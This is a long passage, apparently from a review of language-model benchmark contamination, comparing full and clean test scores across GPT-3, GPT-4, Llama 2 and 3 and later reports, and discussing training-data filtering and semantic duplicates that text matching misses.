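Most published comparisons of full and clean scores follow a method that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had planned to delete text that matched test items before training, but Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so they searched for the remaining overlap and scored GPT-3 again on the clean items. OpenAI had run a similar check on GPT-2, but that model was trained on about a hundred times less data, and often only a few percent of the test items overlapped.

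The researchers used the any-match rule, with n as low as 2 for word puzzles. They accepted many false alarms so that they could be confident the clean subset contained no leaked items. Some flagged items were probably never in GPT-3's training data, because the search covered the whole filtered web crawl and GPT-3 trained on only 40% of those documents.

### What removal did to GPT-3's scores

In 28 of the 42 results that Brown and colleagues list, the full and clean scores differ by no more than one point. In 13 of those 28, the search flagged fewer than a tenth of the items, so removing them could change the score only slightly. On HellaSwag, for example, GPT-3 scored 7 points higher on the 152 flagged items than on the others. Those items make up 1.5% of the test, so they raised the overall score by only 0.1 points.

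The table shows some of the more informative cases. The German scores are BLEU, the DROP and QuAC scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, and the rest are accuracy.

| Test | Flagged | Full score | Score on flagged items | Clean score | Full minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 | 3.0 |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 60% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 2.4 |
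| German to English | 25% | 43.0 | 47.4 | 40.8 | 2.2 |
| DROP (reading) | 93% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 | 7.0 |
| QuAC (reading) | 99% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 | −9.8 |
| Anagrams, easier version | 7% | 40.2 | 76.2 | 37.4 | 2.8 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 43% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 0.4 |
| RACE-m (school reading test) | 25% | 58.5 | 53.0 | 60.4 | −1.9 |

The anagrams are the clearest case of a score gap between the full and clean test sets that memorisation did not cause. The search mostly flagged words that needed hardly any unscrambling and, in a related task on reversed words, palindromes such as "kayak". Removing these easy items made the test harder.

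On the reading tests DROP, QuAC and SQuAD 2, the search flagged more than 90% of the items. In every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. The test prompt supplies the passage, so the model gained little from having seen it. The researchers think DROP's clean score is 7 points lower because the few remaining items are of a slightly different kind. QuAC's clean subset has only 38 items, too few for a useful score.

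The flagged German sentences matched the training data in only one language and were mostly snippets of news. In the translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues, such leaks added little to scores, even with 100 copies. Most of the 2.2-point gap is therefore probably due to a difference in difficulty, though GPT-3 is more than 20 times as large as the models in that experiment. For translation from French and Romanian into English, the clean scores were the same or slightly higher.

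For Winograd, the paper's main text reports 45% of items flagged and a drop of 2.6%, which differ from the figures in its table. A manual check confirmed the leak by finding 132 of the test's problems in the training data in another format. But removing 164 of the 273 items leaves so few that the gap is about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. LAMBADA also had substantial genuine contamination, and its gap was close to zero.

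OpenAI published no results for five tests because its training data contained almost all of each one, leaving no usable clean subset. Four were Wikipedia-based collections for measuring how well a model predicts text, and the fifth was the Children's Book Test.

### The smaller model as a control

PIQA's 3-point gap is about five times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. PIQA's test set came out after OpenAI had collected its training data, but the test's writers had taken some material from web pages in that data. The model might have memorised those pages, or the copied items might be easier.

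To choose between these explanations, Brown and colleagues looked at a model 25 times smaller, with about 7 billion parameters. They reasoned that it could memorise much less, so its score should be less inflated, but easy items would still be easy. The smaller model's score dropped by a similar amount on the clean test set, so they concluded that the copied items were probably easier. They also saw no noticeable difference between small and large models in the gap between full and clean scores on the other tests.

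If the smaller model had memorised nothing, and the flagged items were easier by the same margin for both models, the comparison would give a direct estimate:

inflation ≈ gap of the large model − gap of the small model

Neither condition can be assumed to hold. A 7-billion-parameter model can memorise a good deal, as the 8-billion-parameter model in the translation experiment did. If both models memorised the same items, the subtraction hides the inflation in both. The difference in difficulty may also differ between a weak model and a strong one, so a larger gap in the large model wouldn't show whether memorisation had inflated its score.

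The control therefore makes memorisation a less likely explanation for PIQA but doesn't rule it out. A model trained without those web pages would be a better reference. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their explanation and mark GPT-3's PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk.

### The same search on other training data

In 2021, Google applied OpenAI's rule, with the same n for each test, to its FLAN model. The search flagged 14% of the German-to-English sentences, but the gap between full and clean scores disappeared (38.6 and 38.7 BLEU). On DROP, only 61 of 9,536 items were clean, and FLAN scored 10.6 points higher on those than on the full test, whereas GPT-3 had scored 7 points lower on its own clean subset. One would expect such a reversal when the clean subsets are small and unusual.

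The share of flagged items also depends on the training data. *GLaM* (2021), which describes another Google model, applied the same method to 1.6 trillion tokens and flagged 96% of the first round of ANLI, a test of logical inference. OpenAI had flagged 20% in its version of that round. ANLI takes its passages from Wikipedia, and the FLAN team suspected that its own high figure came from a more recent copy of Wikipedia. These matches probably had little effect, because a model that has seen a passage still has to work out whether a newly written statement follows from it.

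*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM team, which applied its stricter 70% rule in 2022, also pointed out that even heavily matched items may give no unfair advantage. BoolQ, for example, takes its passages word for word from the web, but not its questions.

### GPT-4 and clean sets that were easier

For the results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI switched to its check of three random 50-character strings. If a share p of an item's possible strings occurs in the training data, the chance of flagging it is roughly

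1 − (1 − p)³

The search always catches a complete copy. It catches an item about 88% of the time if half of the item's strings are in the training data, and 27% of the time if a tenth of them are. It could easily miss an item with a long passage followed by a question if only the question had leaked.

On the programming test HumanEval, the search flagged 25% of the tasks, and the score fell from 67.0% to 65.6% without them. On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, it flagged 39 of 100 multiple-choice questions, and the score rose from 76.0% to 83.6%. That would lift GPT-4's overall LSAT result from the 88th to the 97th percentile of human test takers. (The report's "degradation" column shows the percentage change from the full score to the clean one, so its 10% for the LSAT means 7.6 points.)

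A higher clean score doesn't prove that the leak had no effect. GPT-4 answered 64% of the flagged LSAT questions correctly. If it would have got only 50% right without the leak, the leak added about 5.5 points to the full score, and the clean score would still be 7.6 points higher than the full score.

OpenAI concluded that contamination didn't substantially affect the results, because scores generally changed little and rose about as often as they fell. Of the exam sections it lists, 17 had a lower clean score and 15 a higher one. But many of these sections are very short. The multiple-choice part of the AP English Literature exam had 10 questions left after removal, so each was worth 10 points. The best evidence for OpenAI's conclusion is a medical exam with 1,080 questions, where removing the flagged 19% changed the score only from 74.7% to 75.1%.

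### Llama 2's strict test

Meta required stronger evidence before it called a test inflated. For Llama 2, it formed four overlapping groups of test items, based on the share of each item's tokens that appeared in long matches with the training data: less than 20%, at least 20%, less than 80%, and at least 80%. It counted a test as affected only if the scores on all four groups differed from the full test score by more than two standard errors.

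HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU met this criterion for both model sizes that Meta lists, and MMLU as a whole met it for the larger one, which has 70 billion parameters. That model's scores on the cleanest items were below its full-test averages by 2.5 points on HellaSwag, 3.1 on MMLU humanities and 0.9 on MMLU as a whole. Meta reports that the larger model appeared to benefit more than the smaller one. Its gap was larger on MMLU humanities (3.1 points against 2.1) but smaller on HellaSwag (2.5 against 2.8).

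The criterion is stricter than it looks because Meta's figures match the formula σ/√n, which greatly overstates the error for a group that contains most of the test, as it does in the z-scores of Singh and colleagues. In the 1,000-item example with a full score of 72% and 100 flagged items, the clean score would have to be 3.0 points lower to meet it, so the model would need to get at least 99 of the flagged items right. Meta states that no other test appeared to benefit, but it left those results out, and some of them could have had gaps that this criterion could not detect.

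*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training datasets, used the same 20% and 80% cut-offs and did publish the unremarkable results. It tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-baseline, the corpus in which *Infini-gram mini* later found over a quarter of a sample of MMLU questions. On most tests, including MMLU, the full and clean scores were nearly the same. At least for a model of that size, having many test questions in the training data didn't mean a much higher score.

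### Llama 3 and the threshold with the largest gap

Singh and colleagues attributed the small gaps in earlier model reports to strict rules for flagging leaked items. Meta largely followed their advice for its next models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) scores each item by the share of its tokens that lie in matching 8-grams. For each test, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gap across three model sizes. The table shows some of these gaps, measured in points.

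| Test | Flagged | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |

These gaps are far larger than those in earlier reports, but they don't show that leaks raised the scores by the same amount. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the gap is almost the same for the smallest model, with 8B parameters, as for one 50 times larger. By the reasoning that Brown and colleagues applied to GPT-3, this suggests that the leaked items were easier. Memorisation could also explain it if even the 8B model had learned the leaked items thoroughly.

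On BIG-Bench Hard, the gap grows with model size, as it would if larger models had memorised more of the leaked items. But the clean subset contains only 5% of the items. If most of those come from a few tasks that are hard for every model, the gap would also grow as larger models improved on the other tasks. Meta could check this by reporting which tasks the clean items come from.

The method gave no usable estimate for MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval or MBPP, because nearly all their items had high contamination scores. These four include some of the tests developers cite most often.

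### Recent reports and what developers disclose

Developers were still using this comparison in 2026. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a small model, with 654 million parameters, that the carmaker Xpeng built for robots and vehicles. They searched the pre-training data for 5-grams from test questions and answers, giving rare phrases more weight. In the instruction-training data, they also looked for reworded test questions, and had a language model and then people check the matches.

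On six of eight tests, the full and clean scores differed by no more than one point. The score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 78.6 to 76.9, and the score on the programming test MBPP rose from 45.0 to 47.3. Yang and colleagues conclude that contamination had limited impact.

They don't say how many items they removed, but readers can work out a minimum. The model can't have scored above 100% on the flagged GSM8K items, so by the gap identity, at least 1.7 ÷ (100 − 76.9), or about 7%, of GSM8K was flagged. It can't have scored below 0% on the flagged MBPP items, so at least 5% of MBPP was flagged. The true shares could be much higher, and without them readers can't tell whether these gaps are larger than chance would produce.

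Even a gap of 1.7 points can matter for a ranking, since IronLLM led the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K by 1.9 points before instruction training. The result is also little evidence about larger models. IronLLM trained on 6.2 trillion tokens, more than 400 times the usual rule of thumb for its size, and Bordt and colleagues found that a model trained for so long relative to its size can forget even heavily repeated items.

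For Llama 3, Meta published the share of test items flagged as leaked into the pre-training data and the estimated effect on scores. For the post-training data, it states only that it removed exact matches with test prompts. In 2026, the K2 Team and Nvidia reported how much text matching test items they had deleted from their training data. Those figures show how thorough the filtering was, but not how any remaining leaks affected the scores.

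Surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Angulo and colleagues found that many developers disclose even less. A reader comparing two models will therefore rarely find clean scores for both.

### Whether the small gaps are reassuring

Brown and colleagues cautiously concluded from GPT-3's results that either their rule flagged far too much or contamination had little effect. A badly set rule can make two kinds of error, which affect the gap between full and clean scores differently. If 50 of 1,000 equally hard items leaked, and the leak raised accuracy on them from 70% to 90%, the true inflation of the full-set score is 1 percentage point.

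| What the rule flags | Expected gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 leaked items | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |
| The 50 leaked items and 450 clean ones | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |
| Only 25 of the leaked items | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

Wrongly flagging clean items as leaked doesn't change the expected gap between the full and clean scores, but it adds noise that obscures the gap. Missing leaked items makes the gap too small, because those items raise the clean score as well. A loose matching rule like GPT-3's mainly risks flagging clean items, while a strict one like PaLM's mainly risks missing leaked ones.

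The published figures for HellaSwag show how much the choice of rule and training data can matter:

| Model | Rule for flagging an item | Flagged | Full minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Any shared 13-gram | 1.5% | 0.1 points |
| Llama 2 70B | At least 20% of tokens in long matches | 26% | 2.5 points |
| Llama 3 405B | Share of tokens in 8-grams, threshold chosen for the largest gap | 85% | 14.3 points |

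The three models were trained on different data, so the rules account for only part of the difference. But settings can matter a lot even on a single corpus. Jiang and colleagues applied Llama 2's definition to training documents instead of test items, looking for matches with SQuAD. With n = 6, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% reduced the share of documents flagged from 76% to 43%.

A small gap between the full and clean scores can also hide opposite results in two groups of flagged items. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates items whose question alone had leaked from those whose answer had leaked too. On one test, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 got 75.8% of the clean items right, 65.4% of those with only the question leaked and 83.4% of those with both leaked. The full score was 76.6%, less than a point above the clean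 one. On another test, the score on items with leaked answers was barely higher than on clean items (63.9% against 63.2%).

Large inflation is unlikely where a search flagged many items, left a large clean subset and still found almost no gap, as with LAMBADA for GPT-3 and the medical exam for GPT-4, unless the leaked items also happened to be harder. A small gap is weak evidence where a search flagged very few items or nearly all of them. Critics of the rules are partly right, because strict rules do miss leaks, but nobody can tell from Llama 3's gaps how much inflation those rules missed. On HellaSwag, the true inflation could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 14 points. Meta could narrow that range by releasing the list of flagged items, so that other researchers could test a model that has never seen them.

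## Removing the overlap from the training data instead

Developers who delete matching text from the training data can keep the whole test. Their score then covers the same items as other published scores, although a comparison may still be unfair if the other score is inflated.

Deletion also makes a better experiment possible. Researchers can train one model on the original text and another on the text without the overlap, then give both the same test. Both models answer the same items, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Apart from chance, only the inflation part of the full-minus-clean gap is left:

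score with the overlap − score without it = r × (F − F₀)

Here r is the share of flagged items, and F and F₀ are the scores on those items with and without the leak. Researchers can measure F₀ by retraining without the leaked items, but have to estimate it if they only drop items from the test.

The drawback is that noise can hide the effect of the leak. Suppose that retraining without the leak lowers the score on the 1,000-item test from 72% to 70%. If the two models' answers are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 2.0 points, as large as the drop. On the 100 flagged items alone, the scores are 90% and 70%, and the 20-point difference is more than three times its standard error, so it helps to report these items separately. Two training runs on the same data also differ by chance, which adds to these errors.

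### A retrained 7B model

In 2024, *DataComp-LM* applied this method to DCLM-baseline. The researchers flagged every page that contained an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options, then cut the matching strings. For MMLU they searched only for the last sentence of each question, so that they would miss fewer matches because of formatting differences. If the ferry question had answer options, this rule would cut "At what time does it return to Port Ellis?" and "11:15" from the tutor's page and leave the rest.

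They then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens of the cleaned text.

| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-baseline | 51.8% | 77.9% |
| DCLM-baseline without the overlap | 52.7% | 78.4% |

Both scores rose slightly. If word-for-word copies had inflated them by several points, deleting the copies should have lowered the scores by about as much, so inflation on that scale is very unlikely for this model. The researchers conclude that leaked test items probably don't explain the corpus's good results on these two tests.

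The experiment can't rule out an effect of half a point, because each row comes from a single training run. With MMLU's 14,042 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 0.6 points. Training runs also vary, and the researchers say they couldn't explore this variation sufficiently. In another comparison, they list an MMLU score of 50.8% for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of DCLM-baseline, a point below the 51.8% in the table. Neither model's training text had been cleaned.

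The model was also trained on only 276 billion tokens, about 7% of DCLM-baseline's 3.8 trillion. *Infini-gram mini* later searched the whole corpus, so many of the MMLU questions it found were probably missing from this model's training data to begin with. The project's main model was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, which must have included far more of those questions, but the retraining test doesn't cover that model.

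### Removal at both ends

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* removed overlap from the test and, separately, from the training data, so its results can be used to compare the two methods. The researchers, from the Korean company NAVER Cloud and the university KAIST, wanted to know how much a score depends on whether the training text uses the same words as the test. They ranked the documents in a corpus by how well their vocabulary matched seven tests of common sense and school science, kept the best 20%, and trained models on 70 billion tokens of that text. These models scored higher than models trained on a random selection. But a filter that favours text resembling the tests might collect pages that contain test items, so the researchers had to check whether contamination explained the higher scores.

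They first dropped every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the corpus. The advantage, in points, hardly changed:

| Corpus | Model size | Items dropped (of 36,934) | Advantage on all items | Advantage on clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 1.34B | 161 | 4.13 | 4.16 |
| DCLM | 3.33B | 161 | 3.11 | 3.16 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.34B | 163 | 2.86 | 2.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.33B | 163 | 2.05 | 2.10 |

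The dropped items are less than half a percent of the total, but they are unevenly spread. For FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, 106 of the 163 dropped items came from SciQ, a science test that lost just over a tenth of its 1,000 questions. The overall advantage is an average over seven tests, which limits how much these items could affect it. Even if the model trained on selected text had got all 161 items flagged in DCLM right and the model trained on random text had got them all wrong, those items would have contributed only about 1.2 points of the 4.13-point advantage.

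For the second check, the researchers deleted every DCLM document that shared a 13-word run with a test item. This removed 0.13% of 630 million documents, or roughly 820,000. They then repeated the selection and retrained the 1.34B models.

| Training data | Selected text | Random text | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.39% | 58.26% | 4.13 points |
| Without the overlap | 62.17% | 58.77% | 3.40 points |

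The advantage fell by 0.73 points, mostly because the model trained on random text improved by 0.51. Removing leaked items from the training data is unlikely to make a model better at the test, so that improvement is probably due to chance. In earlier runs that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation was 0.26 points for selected text and 0.56 for random text. With that much variation, the change in the advantage has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a fall of 0.73 is unremarkable.

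The researchers think they have ruled out contamination as the explanation for the advantage. Retraining alone shows only that contamination isn't the whole explanation, because noise of this size could hide a contribution of a point or two. The test-side check largely rules out that contribution, since very few items matched and dropping them made no difference. Retraining can also detect an effect that dropping items can't, because leaked pages may help a model with other questions, for instance by teaching it the test's format.

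### A case where scores fell

Retraining takes much less compute when the suspected leaks are in fine-tuning data. *MegaScience* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on four sets of science questions before and after a language model removed suspected leaks from the sets. The average score fell for three sets, from 55.31 to 53.68 for SCP-116K and by less than half a point for the other two. Scores tended to rise for the fourth.

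The researchers take the drops in score as confirmation that they had removed contaminated samples. That may be right, but a sample that closely resembles a test question also helps a model learn to answer similar questions, so deleting it removes that benefit along with the leak. To separate the two effects, researchers could delete the same number of samples that cover the same topics but match no test item, and see whether the score falls as far.

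### Filtering in 2026

Most developers can't afford to train a second large model just to measure a leak, so they usually only filter the data. For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team used decon, a program written for *Olmo 3*. Decon stores the n-grams of the test items and checks each training document against them. The team scanned all its training data against 208 benchmarks, then deleted matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which it says it reports results.

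Matches were rare in every dataset. The highest rates were 0.026% of documents, in a collection of worked solutions and instruction-style data, and 0.017%, in synthetic texts that demonstrate skills such as planning and reasoning. The other 35 datasets with any match had rates of 0.01% or lower. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches removed, while GPQA Diamond and the 2025 AIME competition had none.

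These rates are shares of the documents, so they are a poor guide to how much of a test leaked, which depends on the share of its items that matched. MMLU alone had 117,227 matches, an average of more than eight per test question, though some questions surely matched far more often than others and the count may include MMLU's practice questions. The samples that Nvidia deleted for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* made up only about 0.09% of its post-training data but matched 6.0% of the test questions.

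The K2 Team admits that paraphrases and translations will pass its filter, which also covers only 18 benchmarks. HellaSwag and PIQA are not among them, though the team used predicted scores on these and 11 other tests to help choose its training text. SWE-bench Verified, on which the team reports strong results from its smaller models, is also missing. Anyone who wants clean scores on these three tests has to search the data again, which is feasible because the team released or named its datasets.

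Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller case in *FLUX*. FLUX is a method for turning raw web pages into training text. They ran decon on about 62 million documents, or about 60 billion tokens, to look for items from nine tests. They removed 243 documents (0.0004%), which matched 517 test items. MMLU accounted for 117 of the documents and 322 of the items, so a single page often held several questions. They describe the remaining text as free of contamination, but a search for exact and near-exact copies doesn't justify that conclusion.

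Another step in their method, favouring documents that resemble the training questions of the nine tests, could raise the same scores without any leak. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduced this technique. Such documents need not contain test items, so decon doesn't remove them. When *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* tried the technique, it raised average scores on the seven tests it targeted but lowered the average on four others by 3 to 5 points. FLUX combines it with a more general quality filter, which may reduce the effect. Still, Gowtham and colleagues measured their 1.4-point lead over DCLM only on the nine targeted tests, and it may not carry over to others.

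*QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a corpus of synthetic science texts, reports only 17 contaminated documents among 159.6 million. In all 17, the model that generated the text had repeated questions from GSM8K or MMLU. The developers also read 190 matches with the reading test SQuAD and found that they were false alarms.

### What each method costs

Both methods begin with the same search, and a sample of the corpus isn't enough. In a sample of up to a million DCLM documents, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* found matches for 0.64% of all SciQ questions, while its later search flagged 6.5% of the test questions. A program like decon has to scan the whole corpus again for every new test. An index of the corpus takes more work at first but makes later searches quick, which suits test-side removal.

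**Computing power.** Filtering before training requires no extra training run, but measuring its effect does. *DataComp-LM* estimates that one run of the size it used takes 7,300 hours on an H100, Nvidia's data-centre chip. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 32B model in *K2-Horizon* took about 370 times as much computation, or about 2.7 million hours at the same efficiency. Training runs on this scale are expensive, which is why OpenAI didn't retrain GPT-3 when it discovered the bug in its filter.

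Smaller models are much cheaper to train. A run with 1.4 billion parameters takes about 240 hours, according to the same list. But small models memorise less, so finding no effect in one is weak evidence about a large model. If the suspected text occurs only late in training, a team can also save money by branching from a checkpoint, as Kocyigit and colleagues did.

Removing the overlap deletes very little training data. Xin found that exact matching removed 82 of 1.67 million mathematics problems. The loosest rule, which flagged any problem roughly similar in meaning to a test item, removed 16,067. That is only 0.96% of the problems, including false alarms, which made up 52 of the 59 removals in a reviewed sample.

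Developers must also choose how much to delete around a match. *DataComp-LM* cut out only the matching strings, which can leave a worked solution on the page. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also cut up to 200 characters on each side, split the document there, and discarded any document it had split more than ten times. The K2 Team deleted whole documents, which would also remove every other problem on the tutor's homework page. With so few matches, deleting the whole document seems safest.

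A filter covers only the tests on its list, so it can miss tests published later. One of the six tests in Xin's study, the 2026 AIME competition, came out after most of the 16 training collections had been built. A newer test can still overlap with older training data if its writers took material from the web, as happened with PIQA and GPT-3. Developers can search for those items later and drop them from the test, but by then the model has already been trained on them.

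Outsiders can rarely use either method because, as Zhang and colleagues found, few developers release their training data. Retraining also requires the training code and enough computing power.

### When dropping test items is the only option

If developers can't retrain a finished model, they can correct a known overlap only by removing the leaked items from the test set. Anyone using another team's model has the same single option, and needs to be able to search the model's training data to use it.

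*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, shows that overlap can remain even after a team filters its data. The developers' filter list left out some of the tests they later reported, and further scans found overlap in the final pre-training data. Instruction training didn't remove its influence, so every version of the model was affected.

They therefore also scored the released model on 887 FLORES sentence pairs with little overlap, using chrF, which compares a translation with the reference by matching runs of characters. The model scored 56.6 into Tamil, compared with 56.9 on the full set, and 55.2 into English, compared with 55.4. If the full set has the usual 1,012 sentences, they dropped about 12% of it. The gaps are small, but without a model trained on cleaned text, it is impossible to tell whether they come from memorisation or from the dropped sentences being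 slightly easier.

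## Leaks that text matching misses, and test sets that were withdrawn

A clean subset contains the items that one rule did not flag, and most rules only look for matching text. Suppose the tutor's page had read: "A boat sets off from Port Ellis at 7:40 a.m. and needs 95 minutes to get to Marram Island. After a 25-minute stop it makes the return trip at the same pace. When does it arrive back?" The longest run of words it shares with the ferry question is "Port Ellis at 7:40", which is only four words, so an 8-gram search gives the item a score of 0 and leaves it in the clean subset. A model trained on the page can still answer 11:15 from memory, which inflates the clean score.

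### Reworded and translated test items

When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded test items in 2023, they made sure that text matching would miss the leak. They had a language model reword each item, ran a contamination check on the result, and repeated this until the check found nothing. Their larger models, with 13 billion parameters, reached GPT-4's level:

| Test | Before | After training on reworded items |
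|---|---|---|
| MMLU (Llama 2 13B) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (Llama 2 13B) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (CodeLlama 13B) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Models trained on translated test items also scored highly. One trained on MMLU questions and options in Chinese scored 80.9% on the English test, and another trained on HumanEval tasks in five other programming languages scored 67.1%, compared with GPT-4's 67.0% on HumanEval. LMSYS's blog post *Catch me if you can!* jokingly announced a 13B model to rival GPT-4 and added, truthfully, that OpenAI's decontamination method had found no evidence of a leak.

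These models saw a reworded copy of every item, so the gains are a worst case. Yang and colleagues looked for reworded items in real training data using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each test item, they retrieved the training texts with the most similar embeddings and had GPT-4 judge whether each was a rewording. They found rewordings of 8 to 18% of HumanEval's tasks in samples of two pre-training corpora, and of 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a small instruction dataset written by a language model. They also found overlap between the MATH benchmark's own training and test questions.

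### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied the same two steps to the public training data of Olmo 3, a larger and newer collection. They searched a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

They also defined a semantic duplicate more broadly. A training text counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if it poses a more general problem or only supplies the key idea. One example is an item from MBPP, a test of beginner Python tasks, that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The duplicate is a different program that does the same thing.

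For each test item and each of five training datasets, the researchers took the 0.1% of texts with the most similar embeddings. From these they picked either the closest 100 or a random 100. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs it had accepted. The results differed widely between the four tests:

- **MBPP.** Every item had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest matches.
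- **CodeForces.** For these competition programming problems, the share was 75.9%.
- **ZebraLogic.** At least 49.5% of these logic puzzles appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the last stage of its training. The Olmo team has since corrected this.
- **MuSR.** The researchers found no duplicates of these murder mysteries.

The researchers call the MBPP and CodeForces figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and the judge missed some duplicates, including up to 30% of the pairs in which one problem was only part of the other. But false alarms push the figures up, and a single false alarm is enough for an item to count as duplicated. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% across 500 pairs per problem would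 make about 78% of the problems appear to have a duplicate even if none did. The second check should have removed many false alarms, but the CodeForces figure could still be too high. Counting only the closest match, which gives fewer chances for a false alarm, produces a figure of 28.4%. The MBPP result is much more reliable because the judge accepted about 40% of the randomly picked pairs, far more than false alarms could explain.

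Published filters would have removed very few of these duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The Olmo team had already filtered this data and may have removed the most obvious copies, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well the filters work. It does show that a corpus can pass every standard text search and still contain many texts that pose the same problems as a test.

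### What training on the duplicates did

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half and fine-tuned the 7B version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. These were either exact copies or semantic duplicates they made, for instance by generating a new murder mystery from the same clues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. The table shows accuracy on the original items. Its semantic duplicates are the regenerated stories for MuSR and the paraphrased puzzles for ZebraLogic.

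| Test | Trained on | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

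On MuSR, the model improved just as much on items it had never seen in any form. Removing leaked items can't correct for this, because the model has learned something about the whole test. If a perfect search flagged exactly the half with semantic duplicates, the full score would be 86.0% and the clean score 86.2%, which would suggest no inflation, although training had raised the score by 20 points. Removal works much better with exact copies of MBPP items, where it corrects for memorised answers. Dropping the leaked half lowers the score from 55.9% to 48.8%, not far above the original 46.4%.

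The researchers also trained models on texts that weren't duplicates of the test items but had similar embeddings. Accuracy on MBPP rose by only 2.4 points, within the margin of error, and accuracy on ZebraLogic fell. They conclude that similar topics don't explain the gains. This control is weaker for MuSR, because nothing in the corpus closely resembled its items.

The researchers also tried to reproduce a realistic rate of leakage. They reasoned that if 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts are duplicates, about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied that rate to MuSR by putting four semantic duplicates of each of 125 items into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, models trained with the duplicates were more accurate on the other 125 items than models trained without them, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4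 for Qwen3.5.

More than half of the Olmo 3 difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse on those items, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% accuracy between the fifth and tenth pass. The leakage rate is also less natural than it looks. Beginners' Python tasks are common on the web, and one page can duplicate several MBPP items. The murder mysteries had no natural duplicates, and adding four per item made MuSR stories 5% of the training examples. The experiment shows the possible effect of moderate targeted practice, but not how much ordinary training data has inflated published scores.

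### When a duplicate is just practice

If a worksheet asks about a bus that leaves at 8:10, takes 70 minutes and waits for 15, a student who learns to solve it can also solve the ferry question. Under the broad definition, the worksheet is a semantic duplicate, though most teachers would call it practice. Xin disagreed with Yoneda's team about whether a problem with changed numbers is a leak, and the broad definition goes further than either of them by counting any text that supplies the key idea.

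For judging whether a training text inflates a test score, the text's origin is a better guide than its similarity to the test. Suppose someone who has never heard of MBPP writes an exercise on flattening nested lists. The web probably covers other stock exercises just as well, so a model's MBPP score still predicts how it will do on those and isn't inflated as a measure of that skill. But if someone writes the exercise by rewording an MBPP item, the model gets extra practice on the test's own problems, and its score will be too high. Researchers often can't tell where a text came from, especially if a language model wrote it.

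Dropping every item with a natural duplicate would also distort the test. It would remove all of MBPP and make CodeForces harder, because easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

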